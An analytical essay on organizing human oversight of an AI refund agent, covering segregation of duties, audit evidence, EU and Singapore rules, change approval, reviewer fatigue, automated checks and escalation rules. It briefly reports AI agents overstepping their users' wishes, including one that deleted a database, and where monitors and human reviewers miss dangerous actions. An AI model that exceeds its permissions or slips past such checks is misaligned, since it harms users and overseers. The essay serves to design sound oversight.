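Accountants have long used *segregation of duties*, which means that no one person controls a transaction from start to finish. Typically, different people authorize a payment, make it, record it and compare the records with the bank statement. A clerk who did all four could pay a friend and hide the evidence. An agent that opens a claim, approves it, sends the money and writes the case notes combines most of these duties. Splitting them between two agents that run on the same model may not help much, because both could make the same mistakes. The retailer would separate the duties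 better by letting the agent decide, making the payment system enforce the limit, and having the finance department compare the totals.

People can also use an agent to get around an existing separation. If a clerk may refund only $50 but can set up an agent that refunds $500, the clerk's limit has no effect. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves.

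Separating duties does not require a head office. Two clerks at neighboring desks can divide the duties between them and will catch many mistakes, but they are less likely to resist pressure that falls on both of them. If the same manager judges them on the same target, the second clerk has as much reason as the first to approve a doubtful refund.

Banks apply the idea to whole departments through the *three lines of defense*. The first line is the business that takes the risk, such as a lending team, which must manage that risk in its daily work. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who set limits and challenge the first line's judgment. The third line is the internal auditors, who examine the other two and report to the board.

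For the refund agent, the regional teams and the platform team both belong in the first line. The platform team works at head office, but it builds and runs the agent that creates the risk. A retailer that treats its platform team as the independent check has only one line. The second line could be a fraud and risk unit that has no part in building the agent and no queue of refund requests to clear.

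Some current advice would blur this division. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* distinguishes the accountability of an agent's users from that of the people who build and tune it. But it says the two will merge once agents lead the work, and it lets the person who tunes an agent judge when the agent is ready for promotion "from 'intern' to 'supervisor.'" This arrangement is simple, and the tuner probably knows the agent best, but it removes the separation just when the agent gains the most freedom.

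An independent unit can be as ineffective as a lenient team if nobody has to listen to it. A British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded in 2013 that the banks' three lines of defence had created a false sense of security. Responsibilities had become blurred, and risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money.

### Auditing village roads in Indonesia

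Good experiments that compare central and local monitoring are rare. One of the best, *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. In each village an elected team bought the materials, hired the workers and explained its spending at public meetings.

Before construction began, Olken told some randomly chosen villages that the central government's audit agency would definitely examine their project. The usual chance was about 4 percent. He also tried to strengthen local monitoring by distributing 300 or 500 invitations to each public meeting in some randomly chosen villages, and by attaching an anonymous comment form to the invitations in others.

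To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and worked out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They priced the materials and labor independently and compared the total with what the village claimed to have spent. Some sand always blows off the truck, so Olken also had four short test roads built, to learn how much material disappears when nobody is stealing. These are the approximate percentages of spending on the roads and related works that the engineers couldn't account for:

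| Measure | Villages without it | Villages with it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | 29.1 | 19.9 |
| Invitations | 26.8 | 23.6 |
| Invitations and comment forms | 26.8 | 23.8 |

The audits cut missing spending by about a third. The effects of the invitations and comment forms were too small to distinguish from chance, although the invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent. Olken calculated that the audits saved more than enough to justify their cost.

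Local monitoring did work on one kind of theft. The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, but had no effect on missing materials, which made up most of the cost. Olken's explanation is that workers had a personal reason to protect their pay, whereas a thicker layer of gravel benefits each person too little to be worth a dispute. The refund desk has a similar imbalance. A customer whose refund the agent wrongly refuses will complain, and the regional team will hear about it, but a customer who is wrongly paid has no reason to complain. If the retailer wants outsiders to check for one type of error, wrongly paid refunds are the better choice.

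The audits also had limits. About a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that knew an audit was certain. The auditors found something wrong in 90 percent of the villages, but these were mostly faults of procedure, such as incomplete receipts, which weren't proof of theft. Officials may also have switched to a form of favoritism that the auditors didn't check. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head became about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it. Similarly, if an auditor only confirms that the refund agent's logs are complete, the logs could improve without much improvement in the agent's refund decisions.

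The audits relied on villagers as well as the central agency. The agency's auditors established the facts and read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. Prosecutions were rare, and much of the punishment came from the villagers. The audits seem to have worked best where the village head faced an election within two years. In those villages, only about 6 percent of spending was missing.

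Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalyzed Olken's data in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that the measures to increase participation had a large effect in villages that faced no special audit, but that the effect disappeared in villages that did. They argue that people stop watching when they believe an effective authority is watching for them. If this is right, Olken's averages understate what local monitoring can do by itself. Similarly, a retailer's regional reviewers might pay less attention to refunds if the company announces a central audit of them.

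The experiment didn't test sociotechnical theory, because the villagers who received invitations could ask questions at a meeting but didn't build the road, have training in how to inspect it, or control the money. A skilled refund reviewer who can cancel a payment is in a much stronger position. The villages also had a problem with theft, whereas most errors at the refund desk will be honest, and the threat of an audit does little to prevent mistakes that people don't know they're making. The result applies best to cases where a team knows about a problem and has a reason to overlook it.

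### One case in each region

Some patterns are invisible to a single team, however honest and skilled it is. Suppose the agent occasionally pays a refund twice, and each region normally has one such case a year, or about a 1 in 12 chance in any given month. If all four regions have a case in March, a team that sees only its own region's case can't see the pattern.

The northern reviewer sees a single double payment and corrects it, and has no reason to think further about it. The other three reviewers do the same. But if the four cases were unrelated, the chance of all four regions having one in the same month would be:

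1/12 × 1/12 × 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/20,736

Four such cases would occur together by chance about once in 1,728 years, so anyone who sees all four should suspect a common cause, such as a recent change to the payment tool. But a unit that tracks 1,000 different kinds of error would see a coincidence like this about every 21 months, so it should still investigate before blaming the tool.

The central unit can see the pattern only if the cases reach it. If each reviewer reports half of the double payments, all four reports will arrive only one time in 16. Four reports would be nearly conclusive. Two are more likely to arrive, but they are much weaker evidence, because two or more regions will have a double payment in the same month by chance about once every 27 months. The platform team could search the payment records for double payments without waiting for reports, but it couldn't find a refund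 that looks correct in the records and that only a regional clerk knows to be wrong.

The four reviewers could also spot the pattern themselves by keeping a shared list, much as General Motors' engineers pooled what they knew. That may be enough for a company with four teams, but a company with forty needs to assign someone to read the list.

Comparing regions can also show how well overseers are doing. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, and looking for "outlier" overseers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. If three reviewers reject 8 percent of the agent's proposals and the fourth rejects 1 percent, the fourth may be approving proposals unread, or may work in a region with easier cases. Head office can use the figures to decide where to ask questions, but it needs someone who knows the region to help answer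 them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems in detail, but it doesn't settle where in an organization that oversight belongs.

Article 14 mainly concerns design. The provider of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

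Article 26 covers deployers, the organizations that use such a system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support those people. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

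The same article explicitly leaves deployers free to organize their own resources for human oversight. Either a trained regional reviewer who can overrule the system or a specialist at head office could meet the standard. A clerk who may only click "approve" would lack the required authority, and an executive who has that authority but has never learned how the system fails would lack the required competence. The law therefore supports the sociotechnical principle that authority should match responsibility, but it does not require that authority to be local or central.

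As of December 5, 2026, neither article applies yet, because the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the part of the Act that contains them in July. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III will apply from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The rules for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as toys, will apply from August 2028.

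Other duties already apply. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* says the Act's general provisions and most of its bans began to apply on February 2, 2025. New bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on December 2, 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says the transparency duties have generally applied since August 2, 2026. The transparency duties are the most relevant to a refund desk, because customers who deal directly with an AI system must be able to tell that it is one, unless this is obvious.

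The refund agent would probably stay outside Articles 14 and 26 even after 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of Annex III uses, and deciding whether to refund a pair of headphones is none of these. The articles could apply to the retailer if it also used AI to evaluate its refund clerks, which is an employment use.

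### What Singapore's framework centralizes

The EU wrote its Act for AI systems in general, while Singapore's government launched guidance specifically for agents in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026) and updated it in May and June. The guidance leaves most of the division of work to each organization, but it recommends centralizing agents' identities and permissions in a single system that issues and tracks them. Each identity should be traceable to an accountable supervising agent, person or department.

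Employees can quickly create agents and forget them, and a forgotten agent may still hold a working password. A regional team can list its own agents, but it can't know that another team has given a similar agent access to the same database. IMDA wants the register to help an organization notice anomalies and remove identities it no longer needs. Keeping the register takes no knowledge of local customers, so the regions lose very little by leaving it to a central authority.

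The framework also describes how the drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, decides how much central attention an agent should get. MSD sorts its agents into five levels by how freely they can act. Agents at the lowest levels go through a light process, those in the middle go through an impact assessment, and those at the top may need review by the company's enterprise architects. When an agent comes built into another company's software, MSD also confines it to that software by default, because it may not have been thoroughly tested across several platforms.

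This is a sensible way to ration a small central unit's time. If every new agent needed the same approval, the architects would spend most of their day on harmless ones. The description comes from a company explaining its own policy, though, and gives no figures on how many failures the policy has prevented. Teams could also learn to describe their agents as less independent than they are to get the lighter process, and the center wouldn't see the error. This is cheap talk again, and MSD's reviewers would need some way to check what an agent can actually do.

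Relying on a central unit can also delay decisions across the organization when that unit is unavailable. IMDA recommends that systems refuse an agent's action by default if the people who should approve it are unreachable. If one desk at head office approves the doubtful refunds for all four regions, an outage there holds up every doubtful refund in the company. If each region had its own reviewer, an outage in the north would hold up only the north's doubtful refunds.

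## Who should review an agent's work, and does approval in advance prevent failures?

The best direct evidence comparing local and external review comes from a long disagreement among software companies over whether a change to a program needs approval from outside the team that wrote it. The retailer's closest equivalent is a change to the refund agent itself, such as a new sentence in its instructions. The platform team writes these changes, and they apply to all four regions. The evidence applies less well to a single refund, which is a much smaller decision.

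### Approval from outside the team

The best-known comparison of approval processes is in *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) by DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google research program that surveyed people who build and run software. DORA asked about heavyweight processes, in which an outside body, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board, has to approve any significant change. A change advisory board is a committee that reviews proposed changes. DORA also asked about lightweight processes, which are simple procedures that the whole team understands, such as having a colleague read the code.

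People whose organizations used heavyweight approval were 2.6 times more likely to be "low performers". This may partly reflect DORA's use of speed to measure performance. Low performers took between one and six months to get finished code to users, and a slow committee alone could cause that delay. The result on failures matters more, because approval boards exist to reduce risk. DORA found no evidence that organizations with these boards had a smaller share of their changes fail.

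DORA's explanation is that approvals create large batches. If a team finishes 5 changes a day and a board meets every second Friday, 50 changes go live together, and when something breaks, any of them could be the cause. In the survey, more approvals were associated with slower releases in larger batches, and with more failures.

Almost 1,000 people answered the survey that year, and each estimated how often changes failed in the main application they worked on. A survey like this can't establish causation. DORA observes that organizations often respond to failures by adding approvals, in which case the failures led to the boards. Companies may also set up boards for their most fragile software. If that software failed no more often than the rest, the boards might have been helping. The survey is decent evidence that outside approval is slow, but much weaker evidence that it is useless.

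For *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), analyzed more than one million changes that a sample of firms made to their live systems in 2019. The FCA attributes a quarter of the high-severity incidents that harm consumers and the market to failed changes. Change advisory boards (CABs) were one of the firms' main safeguards for major changes, but they approved over 90 percent of those they reviewed, and in some firms the board rejected nothing all year. The FCA wrote that this "raises questions over the effectiveness of CABs as an assurance mechanism" (quoted in Johnston, *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*, 2021).

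The 90 percent approval rate doesn't show whether the few changes that boards turned down were the bad ones. According to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), a law firm's summary, 1.6 percent of all changes caused an incident, and major changes were twice as likely to do so as standard ones. Perhaps 3 or 4 percent of major changes went wrong, so even a board that could predict every incident would have approved about 96 percent of major changes.

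Boards that rejected no changes are harder to justify, though they may have served another purpose. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) relays the regulator's suggestion that boards act more like "flight control", preventing changes from interfering with each other. It also reports that emergency changes were less likely to fail, although they can skip the usual checks. The FCA wasn't sure why, but speculated that people are more alert to risk in an emergency. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents, so the review doesn't support abandoning governance altogether.

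### What has changed since agents began writing code

Both studies date from before AI agents wrote much code. DORA surveyed the industry again in June and July 2025 for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), and at least 90 percent of respondents used AI at work. Harvey (2025) writes in *DORA 2025* that AI increased how much teams delivered but often reduced stability. Google Cloud (2025) explains that a larger volume of changes leads to instability where teams lack strong automated testing and fast feedback.

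Google has decided to stop running the survey, so there will be no 2026 results to compare with these. The technology journalist Jennifer Riggins discusses the decision in Coelho's *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (2026). She also points out that 61 percent of developers in the 2025 report had never interacted with an AI agent, so even the 2025 survey mostly describes an earlier way of working.

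Faros' more recent *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) draws on data from companies' development systems and finds more output but lower quality at every stage after coding. It disputes DORA's view that good engineering practices protect a team from lower quality. Faros sells software to engineering departments, so it benefits if they worry. Neither Faros nor DORA has tested agent-written code by repeating the 2019 comparison of outside approval with a colleague's review.

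### Amazon's senior engineers

In March 2026, Amazon's website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't complete purchases or check prices. Amazon said the cause was an erroneous software deployment. In a briefing note described in the Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, senior vice president Dave Treadwell said junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that a briefing also linked AI-assisted changes to a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected many systems at once.

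Amazon disputes much of this. It told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents involved AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that it doesn't require junior and mid-level engineers to get such a sign-off. *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents*, a post on the partisan blog Legal Insurrection, describes further restrictions. None of these accounts compares outages before and after the rule, so its effect is unknown. We also don't know whether Amazon ever applied it.

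The reported rule is still worth considering because many companies would adopt something similar after a bad month. It requires a more senior reviewer but doesn't specify how familiar that person must be with the work. Review by a senior colleague who knows the code is close to what DORA recommends, but a senior engineer who approves changes for five unfamiliar teams plays the same role as an advisory board.

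In both cases the extra work falls on the people a company has fewest of. Suppose one senior engineer reviews the work of six juniors, who each produce 4 changes a day, and spends 15 minutes on each change. The reviews take 6 hours a day. If AI tools double the juniors' output, the reviews take 12 hours, and the senior engineer must either let the queue grow or spend half as long on each change.

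### Why people stop reading what they approve

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked users by default for permission before it ran commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 percent. As with the banks' boards, these high rates don't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless.

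An experiment gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

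The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at stake. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automated check. But low stakes can't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the testers had equally little to lose at the beginning.

The decline also makes sense from the reviewer's side. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous and a developer sees 100 a day. On average, the developer sees a dangerous request once every two working weeks. The other 999 could have been safely approved without reading, so the developer learns that reading is a waste of time.

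Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point turned off approval requests or told Claude Code not to ask again about a type of command. Experienced users were already known to be more willing to let it run without approval and more likely to interrupt it. Anthropic cautions that part of that trend may come from people adjusting a strict default setting to their preferences rather than from growing trust.

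People review some requests more closely than others. When Claude Code presented plans for approval, users rejected 39 percent of them, compared with 3 percent of requests to run a command. Some of the users who rejected plans had probably just changed their minds about what they wanted, but a plan also gives the reviewer something to judge. If a courier loses a van full of parcels, a reviewer will probably think harder about one proposal to refund all 140 customers than about 140 separate refunds. However, an agent can depart from an approved plan. The agent at PocketOS was doing a routine task when it deleted the database, and a plan for that task would have looked harmless.

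### More changes than anyone can read

Even an attentive reviewer has limited time. According to The Full FX's *FCA Highlights Risks of Technological Change*, the average firm in the FCA's sample made 35,000 changes in 2019, or about 140 every working day. Coelho reproduces figures showing that Anthropic averaged around 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. If each change took one person 10 minutes to review, the May volume would occupy 52 people for eight hours a day, and the September volume would occupy 625.

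Anthropic is an extreme case, but InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes the same pressure at Spotify. The company responded by changing its testing, its monitoring and its ability to undo changes, none of which requires a person to read every change. Companies that do rely on people reading changes lose part of the benefit of AI. In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey report that the time developers save on writing code often goes into auditing and verifying it.

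The refund desk has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the agent pays 100 refunds an hour in each region without asking for approval. At 6 minutes each, reviewing them all would take 10 hours of work every hour, so the retailer would need 10 more reviewers per region, or 40 in all. The existing reviewer has 12 spare minutes, which is enough time to review 2 refunds.

### Does a second reviewer help?

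A company that distrusts one reviewer often adds another. If each reviewer catches 70 percent of errors, each misses 30 percent, and if they miss errors independently of each other, both miss only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. But if they have exactly the same blind spots, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed, and the pair still misses 30 percent. For cases in between:

Both miss = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

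Here m is the share that each reviewer misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the correlation is 0.5, the pair misses 19.5 percent. If it is 0.68, as it was for the forecasting agents that ran on the same model, the pair misses about 23 percent.

The formula assumes that each reviewer works as hard as before. Someone who knows a colleague will also check the case may be tempted to skim. If two reviewers each catch only half the errors as a result, the pair misses 25 percent even when their misses are independent, which is hardly better than one careful person working alone.

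Anthropic ran its automated check on the same dangerous commands that the testers in its experiment saw. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands and missed 116. The testers refused 6 of those 116, but would have refused about 17 if they had caught them at the same rate as the rest. Commands that got past the software tended to get past the people too, and adding a person raised the total caught only from 937 to 943.

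The retailer would therefore gain more from its reviewers if they knew different things. Two clerks who work on the same desk and look at the same screen are likely to miss the same refunds. A regional clerk who knows the couriers and a finance analyst who sees costs by payment account should miss fewer of the same ones.

### Which check suits which action

Most alternatives to an outside board keep some review in advance but take less of people's time. DORA recommends that another member of the team approve each change, which also satisfies the usual rule that nobody approves their own work. Automated limits also block any change that would raise computing costs above a set amount, even if a colleague has approved it. DORA would keep the advisory board for coordinating teams and for business decisions such as whether to accept more risk to launch sooner. It objects to using boards to catch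 errors because people so far from a change might not understand what it will do.

That objection also applies in reverse to the retailer's platform team. An engineer can check a colleague's edit to the refund instructions for logical mistakes, but neither of them talks to customers. A regional clerk who reads the new sentence before it goes live might immediately notice that it would make the agent refuse refunds to people who return a gift without a receipt. The retailer could easily rotate this job between regions.

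Automated checks handle volume much better than people do, and they don't get tired. Anthropic's check uses a quick filter that errs towards blocking, then a slower stage that rechecks whatever the filter blocked. In an early version, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4 percent. But on 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped what its user wanted, the second stage also raised the share that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent. A retailer could make the opposite choice for large refunds, where an hour's delay does little harm, and accept more interruptions to miss fewer errors.

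In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The check also runs on a Claude model, so it may miss the same problems as the agent it is checking. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the check so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. Human reviewers could do something similar by looking at the order and the delivery scans before they read the agent's reasons for paying.

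Reviewing a sample afterwards takes little effort and is good at finding common errors. A regional reviewer who checks 2 refunds an hour covers 16 in an eight-hour day. Suppose a bad instruction spoils 5 percent of refunds and the reviewer recognizes every spoiled one in the sample. The chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56 percent. If four regions pool their samples in a shared list, with local reviewers still judging each refund, the sample grows to 64 and the chance rises to 96 percent. For an error that affects 1 refund in 1,000, though, the pooled chance is only about 6 percent a day, and any error is found only after the refund has been paid.

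Requiring approval in advance makes the most sense for preventing rare errors that nobody can undo. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when those actions involve high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. Kai, an engineer the company interviewed for *Running auto mode in production*, uses the automated check for all his own coding but approves each action himself when the work affects other teams, such as when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him. He chooses based on who a mistake would hurt, which leaves him few enough approval requests that he can read them.

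Having fewer gates won't be enough by itself. Testers in the vendor's experiment let through more than 80 percent of dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue could explain much. And where an action is almost never legitimate, a person adds little to a flat prohibition. For the refund desk, the result might look like this:

| Action | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
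| Small refund to the original card, clear receipt | Automated rules only | Regional reviewers check a sample and pool the results |
| Refund where customer and courier disagree | The regional reviewer decides | Head office compares the regions' decisions |
| Refund above the limit | The regional reviewer approves a case with the evidence attached | Finance checks the totals |
| Refund to an account the customer has never used | The payment system refuses it | Platform team looks at why the agent tried |
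| Change to the agent's instructions | An engineer and a regional clerk read it, and automated tests run | One region uses it for a week before the others |

A person reviews a refund before it is paid only in the second and third rows. The retailer can test those two approval steps by copying the vendor's method and planting a few wrong refunds, with payment disabled, among the real ones. A 97 percent approval rate is not a concern if the reviewer stops 9 of 10 planted errors, but if the reviewer stops only 2 of 10, the review delays refunds and prevents few wrong ones.

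## When should a case be escalated, and to a local or a pooled expert?

Regional reviewers mostly see the refunds that the agent refers to them, so their oversight depends heavily on when it asks. An instruction to ask "when in doubt" isn't much use, because every refund involves some doubt and reviewers don't have time to check them all.

### Comparing the likely loss with the cost of asking

An escalation pays for itself if it prevents, on average, a bigger loss than the review costs:

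Escalate if p × L × q > c

Here p is the chance that the agent's decision is wrong, L is the loss if it is, q is the chance that the expert catches the error, and c is the cost of the review.

Suppose an agent is about to refund $400 for a television, the refund has a 2 percent chance of being a mistake, and a reviewer would catch 70 percent of such mistakes. A review then saves an average of 0.02 × $400 × 0.7, or $5.60. If it takes $4 of the reviewer's time, the agent should ask. For a $200 television with the same chance of error, a review saves only $2.80, which is less than it costs, so the agent should issue the refund without asking.

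The same calculation gives the chance of error above which asking a reviewer saves money. It is 1.4 percent for the $400 television, 2.9 percent for the $200 one and 14 percent for a $40 lamp. A retailer that sets one confidence level for every refund will escalate too many lamp refunds or too few television refunds.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a similar rule, in which the agent escalates when its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L. For the $400 television, the cutoff is 99 percent. The first rule gives a slightly lower cutoff, 98.6 percent, because it allows for errors that the reviewer misses.

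### Experts who make things worse

Neither rule accounts for cases where the agent is right and the expert overrules it. These cases matter a great deal when errors are rare, because the agent is then right in nearly all the escalated cases. If the expert wrongly reverses 1 in 200 correct decisions, and each wrong reversal also costs $400, these reversals cost an average of $1.96 per review. The benefit of a review then falls from $5.60 to $3.64, which is less than its $4 cost.

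Under the rule in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), an agent that has finished its work should escalate only if its chance of being right is below a cutoff. The cutoff is the expert's chance of being right minus the cost of asking, measured as a share of the loss from an error. If the expert is right 97 percent of the time and asking costs 1 percent of the loss, the cutoff is 96 percent, so an agent that is 98 percent sure should go ahead. The cutoff is higher earlier in a task, because handing over early saves the cost of the remaining steps.

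A driverless taxi in Austin, Texas, received a wrong correction of this kind in January 2026. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus, then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The following month, Waymo told a senator that its cars can reject such advice, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, points out that this car followed it.

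### Agents that misjudge their chances

The rule also requires a good estimate of p, and agents' estimates are often poor. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as predicting which hotel guests would cancel and which loans a lender would approve. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66 percent of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

A model's average estimate of its own accuracy can hide large errors on particular kinds of cases. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80 percent, close to the true 78 percent. But under some conditions its estimate was 38 points too low on loans, and under others it was 27 points too high on spotting toxic comments. A refund agent with the same fault might refer too many claims for lost parcels and too few with doctored receipts, even though its overall referral rate looked sensible.

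The models also differed in how uncertain a case had to be before they escalated it. GPT-5-nano escalated about half the time when the available evidence was 91 percent accurate. GPT-5-mini, from the same family, didn't reach that rate until accuracy fell to 53 percent. So if the retailer's supplier replaces the model, referrals could rise or fall sharply even if no one changes the instructions.

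Agents can learn to apply the rule. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as an escalation, and gave it more time to reason, its share of correct escalation decisions rose from 65 to 87 percent. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, chose correctly almost every time after training on worked examples, but only if the prompt contained the accuracy figure. Without it, the model made up a figure and its score fell to about 84 percent. The arithmetic seems easier for agents than estimating accuracy. Today's best models are stronger than these and may estimate their own accuracy better, but the retailer would be safer measuring error rates on its own past refunds.

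Another approach is to train a second model to estimate how far to trust each of the first model's decisions. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a content moderation study, does this and then uses a separate set of cases to choose the cutoff for escalation, based on the costs of errors and of reviewers' time.

The rule also fails when many errors share one cause, because it values each case separately. If an ambiguous instruction causes 12 wrong refunds a week, a reviewer who catches one and reports it can prevent the rest, so that review is worth far more than $5.60. But the agent may be confident about all 12 and refer none of them, so the retailer still needs people to check some of the refunds the agent was confident about.

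### Sending rare problems to a specialist

In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, Garicano (2000) explains why organizations often have production workers learn the common problems and pass the rare ones to specialists. Suppose a company has four regions, each of which gets a certain type of warranty question once a month, and learning to answer it takes a day. Training a clerk in every region takes four days, and each clerk uses the knowledge 12 times a year. Training one specialist for all four regions takes one day, and the specialist uses it 48 times a year. This kind of hierarchy makes sense when it is hard to find out who knows the answer to each problem. If an AI agent always knew who had the answer, it could send the case straight to that person.

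The number of workers that one expert can support is:

n = 1 / (h × (1 − F))

F is the share of tasks that workers settle themselves, and h is the expert's time per referral as a fraction of a worker's time per task. If h is 0.1 and agents refer 20 percent of their cases (F = 0.8), one expert can support 50 agents. If they refer only 5 percent (F = 0.95), the expert can support 200. A small increase in the share of cases that agents settle alone therefore saves a lot of expert time.

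These spans look generous because h is so small. If an expert spends 6 minutes on a referral, an h of 0.1 means that the agents take an hour over each task, and AI agents are often much faster. In each region, the refund agent pays 100 refunds an hour and refers 8 cases, so it takes about 33 seconds per request. The reviewer's 6 minutes are nearly 11 times as long, so h is nearly 11 and the formula gives a span of 1.25 agents. A faster agent would reduce the span further if there were enough requests to keep it busy.

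Waymo's span is much wider. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The assistants respond when a car sends a request and don't watch the cars continuously. Senator Markey's office asked Waymo and six other companies how often cars send requests, and all seven refused to disclose it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the span is due to rare requests and how much to quick responses.

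*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents to Garicano's model. If the agents know about as much as ordinary workers, the most knowledgeable people start supporting the agents, and the remaining human workers have to take their questions to less knowledgeable colleagues. At the retailer, each region's best clerk might spend all day on the agent's referrals while new clerks ask whoever is left. If the agents know as much as the experts, the least knowledgeable people ask the AI instead.

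In this model, no firm uses AI at both levels, because all the agents have the same knowledge and the one above can't solve a problem that the one below couldn't. A retailer that escalates its agent's difficult cases to another copy of the same agent may gain very little, unless the second copy has better information.

Two of the model's assumptions fit refunds badly. It assumes that workers know when they can't solve a problem, but the refund agent can pay the wrong person without noticing. The model also ranks everyone on a single scale, so an expert can solve everything a worker can and more. *The Turing Valley* (2024) instead gives knowledge two dimensions, with AI better on one and people better on the other. Neither ranks above the other, and together they can solve problems that neither could solve alone. The agent can compare thousands of orders in a moment, but the regional clerk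 knows which courier's depot is in trouble. A case that depends on that local knowledge needs the clerk, even if a more senior specialist is free.

### One reviewer per region or a pool of four

The span formula also leaves the expert no spare time, which is a mistake if cases arrive at random. Each regional reviewer has 12 spare minutes an hour, so nobody would wait if a case arrived exactly every 7.5 minutes and took exactly 6 minutes. But three cases may arrive together after a quiet quarter of an hour, and two of them then have to wait because the reviewer couldn't work on them earlier.

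With random arrivals and handling times, standard queueing theory gives:

Average wait = chance of having to wait ÷ spare capacity

Spare capacity is how many more cases the reviewers could handle each hour. A reviewer who can handle 10 cases an hour and receives 8 has a spare capacity of 2. The reviewer is busy 80 percent of the time, so 80 percent of cases have to wait. The average wait is 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes.

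Now suppose the four reviewers share one queue, and whoever is free takes the next case. Together they can handle 40 cases an hour and receive 32, which leaves spare capacity of 8. A case waits only when all four are busy. The chance of this is about 60 percent by the Erlang C formula. The average wait falls to 0.6 ÷ 8 hours, or about 4.5 minutes, with the same staff and workload. The wait is shorter because a reviewer in the south can no longer sit idle while cases pile up in the north.

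This assumes that everyone is equally quick with every region's cases. A southern reviewer who doesn't know the northern couriers may need longer:

| Extra handling time in the pool | Average time per case | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 10% | 6.6 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 17% | 7 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 18% | 7.1 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 25% | 7.5 minutes | Grows without limit |

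An extra minute per case eliminates the advantage. At 7.5 minutes each, the 32 cases take 240 minutes, which is all the time four people have in an hour, so the reviewers can never clear a backlog.

Waits also depend on how much review times vary. If six out of seven cases take a regional reviewer 2 minutes and the seventh takes 30, the average review still takes 6 minutes, but the average wait rises from 24 minutes to 44. An agent that settles the easy requests and refers the messy ones may produce this mixture. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a related problem where AI reduces the average time people spend on each task but makes tasks wait longer. Errors that a reviewer misses return as rework and join the same queue.

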